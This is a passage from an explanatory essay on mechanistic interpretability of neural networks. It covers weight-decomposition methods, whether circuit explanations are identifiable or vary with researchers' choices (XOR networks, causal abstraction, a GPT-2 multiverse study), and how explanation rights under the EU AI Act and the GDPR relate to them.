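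They then picked two pairs of pieces, each with one piece for "np" and one for "pd", and swapped the output patterns within each pair. The model now wrote "pd" after numpy and "np" after pandas, including in longer passages of code. Its other predictions barely changed, even where it wrote "np" or "pd" for other reasons. They tried only these two pairs, and the training had not rewarded pieces for being swappable. The swaps are good evidence that the pieces carry the association between each name and its abbreviation.

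Removing pieces to erase a fact is riskier, because the model may store the fact twice. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number and randomly disabled one of its two attention layers during training, so that each layer learned to copy the number alone. Their method missed many of the pieces involved, as we would expect of any method that looks for the fewest pieces that reproduce an output.

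They also devised a rough check for hidden duplicates. If removing a piece does much more harm when only the listed pieces are present than it does in the full model, something outside the list is probably compensating for its loss in the full model. They found no sign of this for the two lines of Python, but some for a larger set of pieces that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

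### Tying pieces to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduced a method that reached much larger models by changing what the pieces have to do. The same matrix can be divided in many ways, so the method uses the model's activations to narrow the choice. It learns a set of features, or patterns of activation, and a set of weight pieces, and pairs each piece with one feature. A piece is switched on only when its feature is active.

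They also train each matrix's pieces to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the model's final output. This gives a more direct signal in a deep model, because the effect of a change doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. For a separate study of circuits, they divided all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces.

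To measure how understandable the pieces were, they showed a language model five texts, four on which the same piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Activation-based pieces | Adversarial pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

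They also removed pieces to change a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B. Their method concentrated the effect on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method.

In the sentence where John gives a drink to Mary, one attention head in GPT-2 small attends to the repeated name and helps the model avoid predicting it. Removing just two pieces of this head's weights largely stopped it from attending to that name, which locates the mechanism more precisely than removing the whole head could.

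The comparison with the adversarial method is a little unfair, because Bushnaq and colleagues developed it on all the matrices of a small model together, rather than on one matrix of a large one. The two methods also identify different things. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their measures. One of their pieces can be active because it helps reproduce what a matrix computed, even if the result has no effect on later layers. It may therefore describe the matrix's computation well without being a cause of the model's answer.

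### Real mechanisms or products of the training?

*Paper Summary*, by Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, says that pieces with the required properties are "real, computational structure". The paper itself more cautiously calls them strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, and adds that this requires accepting that networks trained on real data have such mechanisms.

Some evidence suggests that the pieces aren't simply a product of the training. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, in the simplified copies used for attribution graphs, the number of features grew roughly in line with the number available, and many of the new features were narrower versions of old ones.

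But repeating the training from a different random start gives noticeably different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. They suspect there may be a range of equally good ways to divide the weights.

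The division also depends on which inputs the researchers use. Vigouroux and Sharkey needed only 77 pieces for the two lines of Python in the four-layer model, whereas the division based on general text used at least 1,708 on the same lines. One reason is that pieces always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. This also means that no version of the method can separate two circuits that a model always uses together.

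The pieces must also be simple, but nobody has a general measure of simplicity. Some rank-one pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming activations matched V or its opposite. To discourage this, Bushnaq and colleagues penalise pieces that are important too often, but they say they have no reason to think this penalty is the best choice. A different penalty could divide the same weights into different pieces.

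This doesn't undermine the but-for tests, because removing a piece makes a definite change to the original weights, however the researchers found that piece. Removing one piece changed "her" to "his", and that would be true even if another run hadn't produced the same piece.

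## Would two investigators find the same cause?

Two teams that divide the same network's weights into pieces can end up with noticeably different pieces because they started from different random numbers. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, where an explanation of a behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have agreed to use.

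### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and an output that computed XOR, firing when exactly one input was on.

Researchers usually explain such a network either by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting its parts, or by starting with an algorithm and looking for the neurons that carry it out. Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit by itself, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each neuron's activity. In the algorithm-first search, they took two ways of computing XOR and tried to match the steps of each to groups of neurons. They accepted a match if replacing the neurons' activations with ones from another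 input always had the same result as the corresponding change to the algorithm.

| Search | What passed the test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 |
| Circuit first | Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first | Matches for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the second search settled neither which algorithm the network used nor where.

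Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that included more than about two-thirds of the network. No network had just one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one match.

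The training method had some effect on the number of explanations. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, probably because they had less spare capacity, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training for longer, to a much lower error, slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted.

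The problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 circuits that passed in its last few layers alone.

The totals overstate the disagreement, though. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first two differ only in the gate assigned to the output neuron, which receives signals from two neurons, P and Q. One uses "not P" and the other uses "Q and not P". These gates give different results only when P and Q are both off, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs. An experimenter could force both off to test which gate fits. In the same network, four of 56 candidate algorithms fitted, but two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as "on".

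Even so, some of the differences are real. One step of the same algorithm, for instance, fitted two different neurons equally well.

### When any algorithm fits

The algorithm-first search relies on causal abstraction, matching a network to a simpler algorithm so that interventions on the two have corresponding results. A common test case gives the network four items. The network must determine whether the first two are alike, whether the last two are alike, and whether those two answers agree. The hypothesis is that it computes the two answers separately and then compares them.

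Suppose the items in each pair are alike, so the output is "yes". We replace the algorithm's answer for the first pair with its answer from another input, where the items in that pair differ. The algorithm would then compare "different" with "alike" and output "no". If the network also outputs "no" when we transplant the corresponding part of its activations, the hypothesis passes that test. Researchers report the share of such tests that a hypothesis passes.

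It is hard to decide what the corresponding part is. It may not be a set of whole neurons, because a network could store the answer in the sum of two neurons' activations. Researchers therefore use a reversible map to describe a layer's activations in new coordinates, transplant some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. A linear map can only replace the activations with weighted sums of them, while a more flexible map can rearrange them in almost any way.

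Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, under four further conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some activations that would produce each output.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough layers, for the algorithm's steps to fit.

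Roughly, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself, because each layer still contains all the information about the input. Since every output is reachable, the map can then supply activations that lead to that answer.

In practice, such maps fitted networks that could not do the task, so the explanations they supported of how those networks solved it can't have been right. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of several sizes on the sentences about who gave something to whom. With a flexible map, a simple algorithm fitted the untrained models perfectly. On the four-item task, the best flexible map passed more than 80% of the tests on an untrained network.

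### Limits that restore content

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, roughly in step with the model's performance. But linear maps sometimes passed more tests than expected from the model's accuracy, so they too may have been doing part of the task. Some networks also store information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss.

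Another remedy is to test the match on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it did badly. This check is useful but incomplete, because flexible maps did carry over to new examples in their other tests.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They say the network does implement all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because each match gives an experimenter real control over it, but that most of the matches lack explanatory value. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new circumstances, and they expect a match to do this only if it uses parts that belong to the network's own way of working. They cite a study in which linear matches helped predict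 a model's answers when a question about prices switched currencies.

They also concede that if we only wanted to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it's hard to see what more we could demand. They think researchers almost never want that. But someone asking about a single output may want nearly that, and for that person success on new inputs is less obviously the right standard.

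These limits make it possible for a hypothesis to fail, but more than one can still pass. Méloux and colleagues used a strict form of matching, with groups of whole neurons and no rotations, and four of the 56 candidate algorithms in the XOR network described above still passed.

### One model, thousands of settings

GPT-2 small is far too large for anyone to list all its explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) instead measured how much the explanation changes when an investigator makes different but defensible choices. The model's task was again to complete sentences such as the one in which John gives Mary a drink.

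Mahale varied seven choices: how to score connections, what to replace removed activations with, which altered text to take replacements from, how to judge a circuit, how strict a threshold to set, how to word the prompts, and which random sample of prompts to use. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Mahale registered the plan before the main run.

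The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim, and 73.2% of pairs of claims differed. The most common claim, a large circuit mainly in early layers, made up 41.1% of the claims. The second most common, a small circuit mainly in late layers, made up 28.5%.

| What the two investigators have in common | Pairs with different claims |
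|---|---|
| Only the model, task and software | 73.2% |
| The measure for judging circuits | 59.4% |
| Any one of the other six choices | 70.1% to 73.1% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with claims about layers only | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common, and calls the circuits almost disjoint. That figure is misleading for the same reason. By Mahale's counts, 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of at least 25, and such a pair can't score above 4% even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

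Mahale also compared the results with random circuits of the same sizes. Overall, claims from random circuits differed less often, in 67.7% of pairs, which would suggest that the search was worse than useless. The comparison reverses when the two circuits in each pair are the same size, with claims differing in 27.5% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. But this average hides large differences:

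| Connections in the circuit | Discovered circuits: pairs that differ | Random circuits: pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP layer in the model, so the program always describes it the same way.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a second model but had not carried it out when the paper appeared in August 2026. The 73.2% figure is also based on the assumption that investigators are equally likely to use any of the settings that produced a claim, whereas real ones might favour a few.

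Each circuit is meant to explain how the model handles a kind of sentence, so the study doesn't measure how often investigators would disagree about why the model wrote "Mary" in one particular sentence. They could disagree, because even an exact search can find several minimal causes of one prediction.

### Does the disagreement matter?

Several explanations can be true at once. Each of the 85 XOR circuits computes XOR on its own, and each of four different triples was enough to make the neuron M fire on 1111. These explanations conflict only if someone calls one of them *the* circuit. But the two gates proposed for the output neuron can't both be right, because they predict different results when P and Q are both off.

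The two most common claims about GPT-2 small could both be true, although Mahale says they contradict each other. Signals pass from early layers to late ones, so a large circuit mainly in early layers could contain a small one in late layers. Mahale tested whether the circuits were versions of the same mechanism by checking whether they got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, only slightly more than expected from their accuracy alone.

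This test is less conclusive than it seems, because a third of the claims come from circuits of only 10 connections. Those circuits barely perform the task (they were right about 51% of the time), so we wouldn't expect them to succeed on the same sentences. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, but they weren't interchangeable either, because they made most of their few mistakes on different sentences.

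Another reply is that a partial explanation can be good enough for a purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could state the purpose and judge an explanation by whether it helps predict or control the network. This standard is reasonable, but explanations can fail it. The flexible maps failed to predict the effects of interventions on sentences with new names, and a circuit that is right half the time is no use for predicting the model's answers.

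Investigators could also agree on a procedure, and Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about the insides of networks. Mahale's results show that agreeing on one setting is not enough, since 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the most influential setting was held fixed. Mahale proposes that anyone who files an explanation should declare the range of defensible settings and report what share of them gives the same claim. An acceptable share would be at least 80%, or 95% under the strictest standard Mahale considered, but the most common claim reached 41.1%.

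A high share would not show that the claim was right, though. If everyone agreed to use circuits of 10,000 connections, all the claims would match, but claims from random circuits of that size would match too. So an agreed procedure also needs a comparison with random circuits and a minimum accuracy.

### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever uses the system must explain its role in the decision and the decision's "main elements", according to the original text as reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection firm. Mahale quotes the same wording from the version amended in July 2026. The article does not require anyone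 to identify a single cause or describe the system's internal workings.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the main obligations for the high-risk systems concerned to 2 December 2027, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it left unchanged any date it did not specifically address. The right therefore seems to apply already, although suppliers of these systems don't yet have to file the technical documentation that could support an explanation.

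Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The General Data Protection Regulation already provides it for decisions made entirely by computer, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

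The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete record of a network's computation would presumably fail for the same reason. A simple algorithm that gives the same answers as the network might also fail, because it may not be the procedure the network applied.

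The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to the but-for test, and an investigator can check it by rerunning the system with different data, without looking inside.

Two investigators could still give different answers. In the earlier loan example, removing the applicant's negative cash flow changes the "high risk" label if we hold the other data fixed, but not if we let the linked entries adjust. The Court's suggestion doesn't specify which calculation to use.
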